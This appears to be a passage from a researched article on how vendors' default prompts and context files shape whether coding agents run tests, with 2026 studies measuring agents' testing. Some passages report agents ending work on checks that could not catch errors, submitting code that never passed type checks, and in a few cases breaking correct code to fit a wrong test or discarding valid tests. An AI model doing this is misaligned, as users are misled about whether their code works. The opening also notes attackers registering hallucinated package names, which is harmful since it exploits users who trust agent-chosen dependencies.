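Better models would leave attackers fewer invented names to register. Spracklen and colleagues retrained DeepSeek Coder 6.7B on answers that contained only real packages, and its hallucination rate fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its HumanEval score also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) describes a method that removed 88% of hallucinations without this loss. The method uses the registry to decide which names are valid, so, as Churilov points out, an attacker who registers an invented name first can make the method accept it.

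Agents also choose versions of real packages that have known security vulnerabilities, and these can install and import without an error. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) examined 117,062 changes to the packages that projects use and found that agents selected such versions in 2.5% of cases, compared with 1.6% for people.

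## How the default prompts of Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI ask for checks

Users can ask an agent in a message to test its work, but they have to remember to. An instruction in a context file covers every session in one repository, and one in the default prompt applies to everyone who uses the agent. In June 2025 the default prompts of Claude Code and Gemini CLI contained instructions to run checks, and by August the Codex prompt did too. Anthropic later removed or softened many of these instructions for its newer models. By autumn 2026 OpenAI was suggesting wording that makes its models test less.

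### Three places for one instruction

When Claude Code came out in February 2025, users supervised it step by step. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of Anthropic recalled reading every permission request carefully and often refusing, with questions such as "did you check this file?"

By 13 June 2025, Claude Code's default prompt required the agent to run the lint and type-check commands after completing a task "if they were provided to you", according to a copy in *Tools and system prompt of Claude Code*, posted by the GitHub user nmarley (2025). If the agent could not find a command, it had to ask the user for it and then suggest saving it in the context file, CLAUDE.md. If the command was saved, the user did not have to type it again, because the default prompt required the agent to run it in later sessions too.

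Messages and context files remain useful because a vendor cannot know every project's commands. OpenAI's *Prompting* recommends that users include steps in their messages to reproduce a problem, validate a feature and run the linter. OpenAI's *Best practices* adds that this guidance can go in AGENTS.md instead. It also warns that many quality problems are setup problems, such as a wrong working directory or missing tools.

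OpenAI's developers wrote detailed rules in the *AGENTS.md* of the Codex repository. The agent must format Rust code after every change without asking. Before it finishes, it must fix linter errors and run the tests for the part it changed. If those pass, it runs the complete suite, but only after changes to code that other parts share. A similar file for the shop might read:

```
After changing a Python file, without asking:
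- Run `ruff check .` and `mypy shop`.
- Run `pytest tests/test_orders.py` (5 seconds).
If you changed `shop/prices.py`, also run `pytest` (4 minutes).
```

In every session, a context file also takes up part of the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), which is a reason to keep the file short. Anthropic's *Best practices* bases most of its advice on one constraint, that this window fills up quickly and the model performs worse as it does.

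### Published and extracted texts

OpenAI released the Codex command-line program as open source on 16 April 2025, and Willison (2025) quoted its prompt the same day in *openai/codex*. Most of the Codex texts below come from mirrors of OpenAI's repository. Willison also posted Gemini CLI's prompt, under the username simonw, in *System prompt for Gemini CLI*. That prompt contains placeholders such as `${ShellTool.Name}`, so it probably comes from the program's source code rather than from a recorded session.

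Anthropic publishes the prompts of its chat products (Willison, 2026) but not Claude Code's, which is known only from extracted copies. The company Piebald extracts it from the compiled program after every release. There is no single prompt, according to Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts*. As of June 2026, the program contained more than 500 pieces of text and included many of them in the prompt only under certain settings. A copy such as nmarley's therefore shows what the model received in one session.

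### What the 2025 prompts asked for

| | Claude Code, June 2025 | Gemini CLI, June 2025 | Codex, late August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Run them "if possible" | Run them "if applicable and feasible" | "Consider using them", depending on the approval mode |
| Linting | Mandatory if the agent has the command | Mandatory, marked "VERY IMPORTANT" | Depends on the approval mode |
| Type check | Same as linting | Same as linting | Not mentioned |
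| Build | No general rule | Same as linting | Same as tests |
| Unknown command | Ask the user and offer to save the answer | The agent may ask the user | Not covered |

Anthropic and Google were stricter about linting than about tests, although only a test could catch the shop's mistake about orders of exactly 50 euros. Neither company gave a reason, but they may have insisted on linting because it is usually fast and rarely has side effects.

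Google had different rules for new applications. The agent had to build the program and make sure it compiled, but these rules did not ask for tests.

The prompts also contained worked examples, which may have mattered as much as the rules. In one of Claude Code's examples, a user asks for a dark mode and tells the agent to run the tests and build. The agent's to-do list ends with that step, with the explanation that the user explicitly asked for it. In another example, a user asks for a feature to track and export usage statistics without mentioning tests, and none of the four items on the agent's list is a test. In a third, the agent writes tests for a new feature, but the example ends before it runs them.

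In Google's example of writing tests, the agent finishes by running `npm run test`. In another example, the agent rewrites a login module and then runs the linter and the tests in a single command, although the user didn't ask for either.

Both prompts also required the agent to look for a library in the project, for example in the list of dependencies, before assuming it was available. This rule would expose many hallucinated packages, but it can also make an agent too cautious. In a comment under Willison's copy, one user blamed the rule for Gemini CLI's attempt to read a mail file with basic text tools instead of a suitable program.

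### Clauses that discourage testing

Each prompt also contained instructions that could lead an agent to skip a test. Claude Code had to answer in fewer than four lines, and Gemini CLI aimed for fewer than three. These limits covered only text, so running a test did not count towards them. But Claude Code also had to "minimize output tokens as much as possible", and a model could apply that to everything it generates, including commands.

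The rules about initiative were more of an obstacle to running checks. Anthropic allowed Claude Code to take follow-up actions but warned it against "surprising the user with actions you take without asking". It also told the agent to "just stop" after working on a file rather than explain what it had done, which a model could also take as a reason not to run anything. By version 1.0.83 in August 2025, Claude Code also received the reminder "Do what has been asked; nothing more, nothing less", according to the extracted text in *Claude Code Output Style Diff*.

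Google asked Gemini CLI for "directly implied follow-up actions", which could include tests, but also told it to confirm any significant step beyond the request. Users had to approve most commands, and if a user canceled one, the agent was not to try it again unless the user repeated the request.

### How Codex ties tests to its approval mode

OpenAI went further and told Codex when not to test. At first its prompt told the agent that it "should use" a project's tests or build to verify its work. In late August 2025 OpenAI rewrote this passage in a commit titled *feat: decrease testing when running interactively*. NewReleases' *github openai/codex rust-v0.25.0* lists the change among the features of version 0.25.0. "Should use" became "consider using", and a new rule made testing depend on the approval mode, the setting that determines when the harness asks the user before running a command:

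- In the modes `never` and `on-failure`, the agent runs tests and linters on its own initiative. In the first it never asks the user anything, and in the second it asks only after a command has failed.
- In the modes `untrusted` and `on-request`, it holds off until the user is ready to finalize the work. Until then it suggests the tests as a next step and waits for an answer.
- If the task is itself about tests, such as fixing one or reproducing a bug, the agent may run them in any mode.

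OpenAI's stated reason is that these commands take time and slow down the user. In `on-request` mode, the harness runs most commands in a sandbox without requiring approval, so a lack of permission doesn't explain the skipped checks there. An agent that hands over untested code in this mode may be following OpenAI's instructions.

The rule applies only "in the absence of behavioral guidance", so an instruction in AGENTS.md to run the tests without asking should override it.

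In September OpenAI introduced GPT-5-Codex, a model trained for coding agents, with its own prompt. In `never` mode, the *gpt 5 codex prompt* of 1 October requires the agent to "validate your work before yielding", that is, before it ends its turn. *gpt_5_codex_prompt.md*, a version from a development branch a week later, also contains an exception to the rule about local testing patterns. Codex was normally not allowed to add tests to a project that had none. In `never` mode it could write some to check its work, but it had to delete them before finishing, so the user could not rerun them after the next change.

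### One request under three prompts

Suppose the shop's repository has a pytest suite and a README with the command to run it, but no context file. A user writes "Orders of exactly 50 euros should ship free", and the agent changes `<=` to `<`. The table shows what an agent would do if it followed the prompts literally. Real models do not always do so.

| Agent and situation | Deciding clause | Does the agent run the tests? |
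|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, June 2025 | Verify with tests "if possible", but do not surprise the user | Probably |
| Gemini CLI, user approves the command | Separate step for tests | Yes |
| Gemini CLI, user cancels the command | Do not repeat a canceled command | No |
| Codex in `on-request` mode | Hold off until the user is ready | Only if the user agrees |
| Codex in `on-request` mode, asked to reproduce the bug first | Exception for tasks about tests | Probably |
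| Codex in `never` mode | Run tests on the agent's own initiative | Yes |

In `on-request` mode, Codex makes the change, offers to run the tests and ends its turn. If the user likes the change and moves on without answering, nobody runs the tests. Codex may run tests without being asked if the user phrases the request as a bug to reproduce.

Even running the tests would not check the new rule unless one of them used an order of exactly 50 euros. Codex's prompt allowed, but did not require, the agent to add a test where the project had an obvious place for one.

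### Crush: asking less and testing more

Vendors' prompts also influence other companies' agents. OpenAI's guide *gpt 5.3 codex* recommends that developers who build their own harness start from one of its Codex prompts. Crush, an open-source agent from the company Charm, had a rule almost identical to Claude Code's, with CRUSH.md in place of CLAUDE.md. Hoxha, in *chore: improve coder prompt*, replaced it:

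| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Verify the solution "if possible" | "Test after each significant change", then run the relevant suite |
| Linting and type checks | Mandatory if the agent has the commands | Run them if CRUSH.md or another memory file contains the commands |
| Unknown command | Ask the user if a search fails | Look in the project's files; ask only as a last resort |

Hoxha added 112 lines to Crush's prompt and removed 12. The agent is now told to act if it is 70% confident in an approach and to check the result with tests. Hoxha also put "What's the command to run tests?" on a list of questions it must not ask. These changes made Crush ask less and test more often, unlike OpenAI's earlier decision to have Codex ask before testing so that users would not have to wait. Hoxha kept the four-line limit and the instruction to "just stop" after working on a file, so some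 of the old conflict remains.

Crush works with models from several vendors, which is a good reason to make its instructions explicit. In the interview with Wu and Shihipar, Willison said that models from a year earlier couldn't judge whether a change needed a test, and that relying on a model's judgment stops working when a product also has to support cheaper models.

### Shorter prompts for newer models

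Anthropic, by contrast, deleted the lines about verifying a solution with tests and about linting and type checks when it released Claude Code 2.0 with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compares the visible parts of the old and new prompts, which shrank from 188 to 169 lines. Anthropic also relaxed some of the clauses that discouraged checks. The four-line limit became a guideline, and the agent was told to briefly confirm that it had finished rather than "just stop". The article suggests that reinforcement learning had made the deleted instructions unnecessary, which is plausible but a guess.

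Instructions about verification later returned to the prompt. Wu said in July 2026 that it had told Claude to always verify changes to the front end, the part of an application that users see. The team softened this because someone who asks for a quick text change may not want the agent to start the application and check the result. The new wording tells Claude to run the application locally after larger changes to the user experience. Wu was still not satisfied, because the wording does not define a large change and small changes may need testing too.

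This was part of a larger cut, in which the team shortened the prompt by 80% for Opus 4.8, Fable and later models. Shihipar said that examples had made these models less creative, and that prohibitions that conflicted with a user's instructions confused them. Older models still received the full prompt, so the same version of Claude Code could include different instructions about testing depending on the model.

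OpenAI's texts changed less uniformly. In September 2026 Codex still included a prompt for GPT-5.1 with a full section on validation, as Tech Dev Notes' *gpt_5_1_prompt.md* shows. The rule about approval modes had become slightly weaker. `on-failure` was no longer among the modes in which the agent tests on its own initiative, and in `never` mode the agent "can" run tests, whereas the earlier text told it to. The same prompt includes an instruction to carry changes through to verification, but elsewhere gives running the tests as a good example of something to offer the user afterwards.

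Other Codex prompts became much shorter, partly because some of their text moved elsewhere. *gpt-5.1-codex-max_prompt.md* was 12 KiB long in November 2025 and contained the validation rule for `never` mode. In January 2026, according to the file's commit message, OpenAI began generating the text about approvals separately and sending it at the start of each session. The file was then 7.4 KiB long. The prompt for the later GPT-5.3-Codex had no section on testing, but it included instructions to see changes through to verification and to tell the user if the model could not run the tests.

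OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns developers that GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's newest models, may have the opposite problem and test small changes more broadly than necessary. It suggests telling the model to run the appropriate tests and to repeat or extend them only after new changes, failures or unresolved concerns. It also warns that the model is more sensitive to files such as AGENTS.md and recommends checking them. An old instruction to run the full test suite after every edit could now add more time than it did with a model that often ignored it.

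OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide to the next version, suggests telling the model not to write new tests unless the user asks for them, the repository requires them or they would catch a specific regression that existing tests miss. This advice is only about writing tests, and the same guide recommends asking the model to verify the outcome before it finishes. Both guides offer text for developers to adapt, so they do not show what Codex's own default prompt contained in late 2026.

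### Why the wording cannot explain the behavior

The vendors changed their models at the same time as their prompts. Claude Code 2.0 arrived with Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-5-Codex followed OpenAI's August commit within weeks. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* describes GPT-5-Codex as suited to both interactive work with a developer and long tasks done alone, the two situations that the approval rule distinguishes. If Codex tested less in interactive sessions that autumn, the prompt or the training could have been responsible. Reinforcement learning can make an agent test more often without any new instruction, as it did in Du and colleagues' experiment.

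Vendors also write prompts in response to what their models do. A rule that the agent "MUST" run the linter suggests that it often didn't, and advice to limit testing suggests that the model already tests a lot. Comparing only the prompts could therefore make strict instructions look ineffective, because vendors give them to the models most likely to skip checks.

Anthropic's team tests prompt changes on large sets of tasks, but Wu said that even these tests do not give the team "complete confidence" that a change is an improvement. Measuring the effect of an instruction requires giving the same model the same tasks with and without the instruction.

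## Experiments on how often agents test, and what instructions change

Several research groups made this comparison in 2026. Instructions about testing clearly changed what agents did and often changed the cost of a run, but no group found a significant change in the number of tasks solved. Models also differ greatly in how much they test under the same prompt, and telling a model to test adds little if it already does so.

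### Six models build one service

*Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) mainly examines how the format of a specification affects the code that models write. Canedo, a researcher at Siemens, had six models build the same small web service in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types. The service tracks users, projects, tasks and comments, and other programs call it through 25 addresses, or routes. Each model received the same design in five formats, from ordinary prose to TypeScript declarations, and built the service three times from each, for 15 trials per model and 90 in total.

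Every trial began in an empty directory, so there were no existing tests to run. The agent could read and write files, run commands, and call a tool named `done` when it considered the work finished. The harness recorded two kinds of check: runs of the TypeScript compiler, which here only checked types, and runs of a demo script that used the finished service from end to end.

| Model | Compiler runs per trial | Share of compiler runs that passed | Trials in which the agent ran the demo | Quality score (1–10) |
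|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1 | 53% | 100% | 8.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6 | 61% | 80% | 6.55 |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 | 13% | 53% | 7.08 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.7 | 17% | 40% | 6.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.7 | 22% | 20% | 6.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 | 10% | 0% | 6.35 |

Canedo treats the demo rate as a sign of how capable a model is. The scores support this only loosely, since GPT-5 wrote better code than Haiku 4.5 but ran its program less often. Ranked by demo rate, the models group exactly by vendor, with Anthropic's first, OpenAI's second and Google's last. The rate also rises with release date, from Gemini 2.5 in mid-2025 to Sonnet 4.6 in early 2026. Both patterns are consistent with the habit coming from training, but six models are too few to separate the effect of vendor from that of release date.

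The samples are small, and Canedo reports no significance tests. GPT-5 ran the demo in 8 of 15 trials, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 79%. Gemini 2.5 Flash never ran it, but its true rate could still be as high as about 22%. The difference between Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash is far too large to be due to chance, but GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini differ by only two trials, which could easily be chance.

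It also matters whether the prompt asked for these runs, but Canedo's paper doesn't print the implementation prompt, which was the same for all models. The prompt probably mentioned the demo, because Canedo describes a trial as writing files, compiling, fixing errors, running demos and signaling completion, and the harness looks for a demo script with a fixed name. If the prompt told agents to run the script, Gemini 2.5 Flash disregarded that instruction 15 times; otherwise, Sonnet 4.6 ran the script 15 times without being told to.

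Canedo identifies three ways in which runs went wrong:

- In a "compilation death spiral", the agent fixes one type error, causes another, and uses up its turns. Canedo attributes this to Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, although GPT-5-mini ran the compiler less often than Sonnet 4.6 did.
- In "premature termination", the agent writes its files and stops. Gemini 2.5 Flash finished after an average of 12.5 turns.
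- In "perfectionist iteration", the code compiles early but the agent keeps rewriting it to match the specification more closely. With one of the formats, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 38 turns and over a million tokens, the pieces of text that models process and vendors charge for.

According to Canedo, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped "without compiling or testing", but it ran the compiler about twice per trial. Only 10% of those runs passed, or about one clean compile in five trials. Most of its submissions had therefore probably never passed the type check, even though the agent had received the error messages. For GPT-5, the same calculation gives about one clean compile in two trials. A program that fails the type check may still run, because the tool that starts the demo removes the type declarations without checking them.

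These results don't show whether the agents that ran their programs delivered more correct ones, because Canedo used no hidden tests. Sonnet 4.6 graded all the code, including its own, mainly on how well the code followed the design, and a script counted the routes that had any code behind them. Gemini 2.5 Flash covered a third of the routes when the specification was in prose and all of them when it was in TypeScript declarations, and it never ran the demo in either case.

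### Few new test files, many solved tasks

Chen and colleagues did use hidden tests in their 2026 study, which found that agents' test files print more values than they check. The study covers 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. In 3,000 of them, six models each attempted all 500 tasks with a standard prompt. The other 2,000 used a changed prompt. The models worked in mini-SWE-agent, a harness whose only tool is a terminal. Its standard prompt includes the sentence "Test edge cases to ensure your fix is robust", so even the baseline prompt encouraged testing.

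| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

The three models that wrote test files most often also solved the fewest tasks, but this is weak evidence about testing because the models differ in other ways too. Within a single model, the difference mostly disappears. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, wrote test files on 97.5% of the tasks it solved and 97.8% of those it didn't. Agents ran their new tests more often on unsolved tasks (6.45 times, compared with 4.82 on solved ones), probably because hard tasks take more attempts.

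GPT-5.2's 2.4% does not mean that it skipped testing on the other 97.6% of tasks. Chen and colleagues counted only new Python files whose names marked them as tests, such as `test_prices.py`. Suppose an agent corrects the shop's `<=` to `<` and then enters these two commands:

```
pytest tests/test_orders.py
python -c "from shop.prices import order_total; print(order_total(5000, False))"
```

An agent that has run the project's existing tests and tried the exact case in the request would still count as having written no test. A new script named `reproduce.py` would not count as a test either.

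*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) confirms that GPT-5.2 did run code, though not much. The study counted every run of a test framework or Python script in 7,745 published trajectories. GPT-5.2 averaged 2.0 runs per task in mini-SWE-agent, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 18.7 in another harness, OpenHands.

Newer models also differ in how often they run tests. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) describes three tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both solved in all five attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol started a test framework 3.4 to 4.6 times per attempt, and Opus 5 6.6 to 12.4 times. In one example, GPT-5.6 Sol ran a single test file after its last edit and stopped. Opus 5 ran the tests for the part it had changed, then the complete suite, and finally listed the files it had modified. Badertdinov and Golubev picked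 these tasks as illustrations, but they also compared 60 pairs of agents that shared a harness and had solve rates within one percentage point of each other. Every pair differed clearly in the number of actions, the share of time spent exploring, or the number of test runs.

Giving a model more time to think does not seem to make it test more. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised Claude Opus 4.8 from its lowest to its highest effort setting, its actions per task rose from 31 to 54, but its test runs rose only from 4.7 to 5.4, a difference that could be chance. The model used most of the extra actions to read code. It also reviewed its changes after the last edit in 67% of runs, up from 13%.

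### The same tasks with a different instruction

Chen and colleagues then changed the instruction for four of the models and reran the same 500 tasks. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file that runs. For Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, they removed the sentence about edge cases and prohibited new test files and scripts.

| Model | Instruction | Tasks with a new test file | Tasks solved | Input tokens |
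|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 12 → 478 | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 310 → 489 | 371 → 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 488 → 151 | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 442 → 73 | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

Chen and colleagues found that agents started or stopped writing test files as instructed on 36.8% to 93.2% of tasks. The lowest figure, for Gemini 3 Pro, understates how well it followed the instruction. It had already written test files on 310 tasks, and when told to write them, it did so on 184 of the other 190. Telling agents not to write test files was less effective, and Kimi K2 Thinking still wrote one on 151 tasks.

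None of the changes in solved tasks is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved 27 tasks it had failed before and failed 27 it had solved, so its total stayed the same. Each prompt ran only once per task, so a second run with the old prompt might have changed which tasks were solved just as much. DeepSeek's results give an idea of this noise, because it gained 11 solutions and lost 3 even on the 54 tasks where it wrote no test file under either prompt.

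Because of the noise, the experiment could also have missed a real loss. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6.4 percentage points worse to 1.2 better. Both models that were supposed to stop writing tests solved fewer tasks, 22 fewer out of 1,000 between them, and Chen and colleagues state that their results do not establish equal effectiveness. Some of the old and new runs also used different versions of the harness.

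The effect on resource use was much clearer. The prohibition halved Kimi K2 Thinking's input text per task and cut the number of calls to the model by 35%. The request to write tests increased GPT-5.2's output by 20%. Gemini 3 Pro's resource use did not change significantly, perhaps because it had already been writing tests on most tasks.

### Instructions in context files

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) examined whether context files help agents solve tasks. The study used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Alibaba's Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder.

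The agents worked on two sets of tasks. None of the projects in the first set, SWE-bench Lite, had a context file, so each agent generated one, as its vendor recommends. The team built the second set for the study, using 138 tasks from 12 less well-known Python projects whose developers had supplied context files. Many changes in these projects came without tests, so a model wrote the hidden tests, and the team loosened those that were too closely tied to the developers' solution.

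| Context file | Tasks | Change in share of tasks solved | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by a model | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 points (p = 0.87) | +20% |
| Generated by a model | Smaller projects | −2 points (p = 0.37) | +23% |
| Supplied by developers | Smaller projects | +2.4 points (p = 0.21) | about +19% |

Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the files had no effect. None of the three changes in success is statistically significant, but the increases in cost are. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones, by about four points.

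All four agents ran more tests, searched more and read more when they had a context file. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise.

To separate the effect of testing instructions from that of the rest of the context file, Gloaguen and colleagues had a model delete those instructions from the generated context files and ran GPT-5.2 again. The cost per task fell by 16% on SWE-bench Lite and 21% on the smaller projects. The share of solved tasks rose from 54.4% to 57.7% on SWE-bench Lite and fell from 68.1% to 66.7% on the smaller projects, but neither change was significant. For this one model, the testing instructions raised the cost without measurably improving the results.

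One reason may be that the agent could find the same information elsewhere. When the team deleted all other documentation from the smaller projects, the generated files did help, by 2.7% on average. A list of test commands is probably most useful in a project that doesn't explain them anywhere else.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026) reports a similar comparison with newer models, using Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. The agents worked with no context file, with the whole file in the prompt, or with wiki pages they could consult. Khatri graded 288 runs on up to 17 tasks from three Python projects.

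| Agent | No context | File in the prompt | Wiki pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

With so few tasks, the experiment could only have detected a very large effect. In Khatri's own simulation, a true difference of 30 points had a 57% chance of being detected, and detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks.

Khatri tested agents on opshin, a compiler whose context file includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran the whole suite 3.67 times per attempt. It did so 2.44 times with the file in the prompt and 1.67 times with the wiki, and the average attempt took about 34 minutes instead of 45. Khatri noticed the pattern only afterwards, in a handful of tasks, and Codex's running time did not change. Still, the pattern suggests that specific information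 about a test suite can save time. A context file can lead to less testing as well as more, depending on its contents.

Khatri also looked at attempts that failed only a few hidden tests. One task required code that renews a login token before it expires, but the agent wrote code that retries after a request fails. The code passed 109 tests and failed one. A general instruction to run the tests would not have helped, because no test available to the agent covered the difference.

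### What agents lose when they cannot run code

These results could be read as evidence that testing is useless for coding agents. Lin and colleagues provide better evidence for this than any of the experiments above, because they barred agents from using existing tests as well as new ones. They gave Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 the same 200 SWE-bench tasks under several rules. Under the strictest rule, the prompt prohibited tests and project scripts, and the libraries the project needed were missing, so an agent that disobeyed got only an error.

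The two agents' average solve rate was 1.25 percentage points lower under this rule than with unlimited runs, which is not a significant difference. In one of the two sets of 100 tasks, Claude Code solved 63 without running the project's code and 64 with unlimited runs. Under the rule, it also used 56–62% fewer tokens and took about half the time.

Lin and colleagues considered whether the models simply remembered the solutions, in which case they would not need tests. They repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, whose training data ends before the release of SWE-bench Verified, and it solved 10% of the tasks either way. This is only weak evidence against memorization, because the fixes were public before the benchmark was, and a model that solves only 10% of tasks has little room to do worse. OpenAI found that leading models can reproduce some of the original fixes, which is a reason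 to take the possibility of memorization seriously.

Even without memorization, a test can only raise the score in a particular kind of case. The agent's first attempt must be wrong, a check must expose the mistake, and the agent must then repair it. With an allowance for wrong tests, the effect on the share of solved tasks is therefore

```
gain = w × d × r − h
```

where w is the share of tasks on which the first attempt is wrong, d the share of those mistakes that the agent's checks expose, r the share of exposed mistakes that it repairs, and h the share of all tasks on which a bad test spoils a correct solution. Suppose w is 40%, d is 15%, r is 50% and h is zero. The gain is then 3 percentage points, about the margin of error in Chen and colleagues' comparison of 500 tasks.

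Lin and colleagues' data suggest that d is low for strong agents. Of the tasks that Claude Code and Codex failed, 81–100% had passed the agent's own checks, which makes them silent misses. In 54–66% of all cases, the agent made a single edit and never revised it. By contrast, only 11% of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's failures had passed its own checks, so its checks usually detected a problem, but it could not fix it.

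### Why the checks expose so few mistakes

An agent in a well-tested project gets feedback from the existing tests whether or not it writes new ones. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Gloaguen and colleagues, it could run those tests under every prompt, so the researchers measured only the value of additional testing. Existing tests also seem to be slightly better evidence that the code works. *Done, But Still Working* (2026), a study of when agents should stop, analyzes the first passing check in 893 runs by the model Qwen3.6-27B. The success rate was 72% when that check ran the test file to which the hidden tests belong, and 60% when it ran other project tests or only the agent's own script. Easy tasks may account for part of the gap, since the right test file is easier to find when the problem is clear. Existing tests can't explain everything, though, because Lin and colleagues'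 agents did almost as well without them.

Many checks could not have caught the mistake. In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) recorded 3,730 checks that GPT-5.6 Sol ran while fixing bugs, and repeated each one on the original code, the agent's code and the developers' fix. A check that also passes on the original code, like the shop's test with an order of 60 euros, cannot show whether the bug is gone. Of the passing checks they could compare, 46.0% were of this kind or otherwise misleading. In 23.8% of ordinary runs, the agent finished with no better evidence than such checks.

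Xu and Wu then had the harness tell the agent when its test also passed on the original code. Compared with a general reminder to reconsider the evidence, this reduced the share of runs that ended with inadequate evidence by 7.8 percentage points. It did not detectably change the number of solved tasks, at least at this scale.

An agent can still write the same misunderstanding into both the code and the test, as it did in the shop's third test. More than half of the assertions that Chen and colleagues examined require one exact value, and the agent chooses that value when it writes a new test. *TDD-Agent* (2026), which describes an agent that develops tests and code together, found that most of the agent's failed programs passed its own tests. In fewer than 10% of failures, the agent had broken correct code to satisfy a wrong test or discarded a valid test to keep faulty code.

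In the benchmark *FeatureArc* (2026), agents extend a program in stages, and a passing self-test only weakly predicted success. Stages that ended with a passing self-test passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time, compared with 45.2% for stages that ended with a failing one. In 239 of the failed stages, the agent's checks had covered every criterion in the specification, and the earlier work was sound. Most of these failures (54.4%) came from wrong logic or a misread specification.

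If misreadings are the main obstacle, clearer requests should help more than extra tests, and some evidence supports this. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite the issue descriptions in SWE-bench Lite in more detail. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, a far larger change than any instruction about testing produced. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of clearer descriptions, because the model that wrote them had seen the developers' fix. The team told it not to reveal the solution, but it could still include details that the hidden tests check.

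### Where testing may still pay off

Some evidence suggests that testing does help. According to *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), agents that spend a larger share of their steps on validation tend to solve more tasks, with a correlation of 0.50. Strong agents spend 35–37% of their steps on validation and weak ones 12–19%, regardless of how complex the task is. This does not show that testing causes success, because better models may both validate more and solve more tasks. Ye and colleagues' comparison is more convincing because it uses attempts at the same task by the same model. Their gap of 4.2 points is about the size you would expect from a modest real benefit, and it lies within the range that Chen and colleagues' experiment could not rule out for Kimi K2 Thinking.

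*ExecCritic* (2026) describes a case in which a test helped an agent find the source of a bug in Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. The agent first changed an unrelated part of the code. A test that another model had written then displayed the badly formatted text, which led the agent to the file that produced it. The final version passed the official tests but still contained the unnecessary first change.

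The benchmarks may also understate the value of testing because they mostly reward narrow fixes. A SWE-bench task is usually a single correction in a mature project, and the grading runs only some of the project's tests. An agent that runs the complete suite and repairs something it broke elsewhere may therefore score no higher. Code that crashes immediately also gets the same score as code that fails in one rare case, although the first would give the user much more trouble.

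The experiments that compared instructions and had hidden tests all used Python projects, most of which had existing tests and a developer's fix to compare against. A new program has neither, and its parts have not yet worked together. Canedo's agents had to build a new service, and in 46 of the 90 trials they never ran its demo.

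## Twenty-six testing instructions for one compression program

In September 2026 the programmer Dan Luu published an experiment in which agents wrote a complete new program with no existing tests. He tried 26 prompts to find out whether naming a testing technique makes the program more reliable.

The task was to implement Zstandard (Zstd), a widely used compression format, in Rust. Luu had already used this task in a comparison of programming languages, where the agents had the format's published specification but no internet access.

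One of the 26 prompts contained no testing instruction. Most of the others added a few words that named a technique or a tool, such as "Use test-driven development". In four more conditions, the agent had a skill file about testing. The agent was always Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, at either medium or xhigh reasoning effort. Luu ran each combination about 80 times, for roughly 4,800 runs in all. A run counted as correct only if the program passed every hidden test.

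### Most instructions did worse than none

No condition stood out by a wide margin. Agents without a testing instruction scored well above average and ranked ninth out of 30, while agents told to use test-driven development ranked 24th. The agents without an instruction also wrote tests, with Rust's built-in framework, so the result reflects the effect of extra instructions and does not show that testing is useless.

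Luu warns against reading much into the exact order. The joke prompt "Make no mistakes" came sixth, although Luu could not distinguish the behavior of agents given it from that of agents given no instruction. Chance alone can produce such gaps. If about half of runs are correct, two equally good conditions with 160 runs each can easily differ by 5 percentage points, and about one pair in twenty will differ by more than 11.

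Agents given a popular skill from a collection called ECC did almost as well as agents given no instruction. That score can mislead, because 7 of the 160 agents never opened the skill file and 9 opened it late, and all 16 wrote correct programs. The agents that the skill clearly influenced had below-average results. The agents that skipped it may have differed in other ways too, so this comparison is not conclusive either.

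### Using a technique in name only

Luu also found that most agents relied on ordinary unit tests regardless of instructions, and added a little of the testing technique named in the prompt, often late in the run.

| Technique | How it works | What happened in 160 runs |
|---|---|---|
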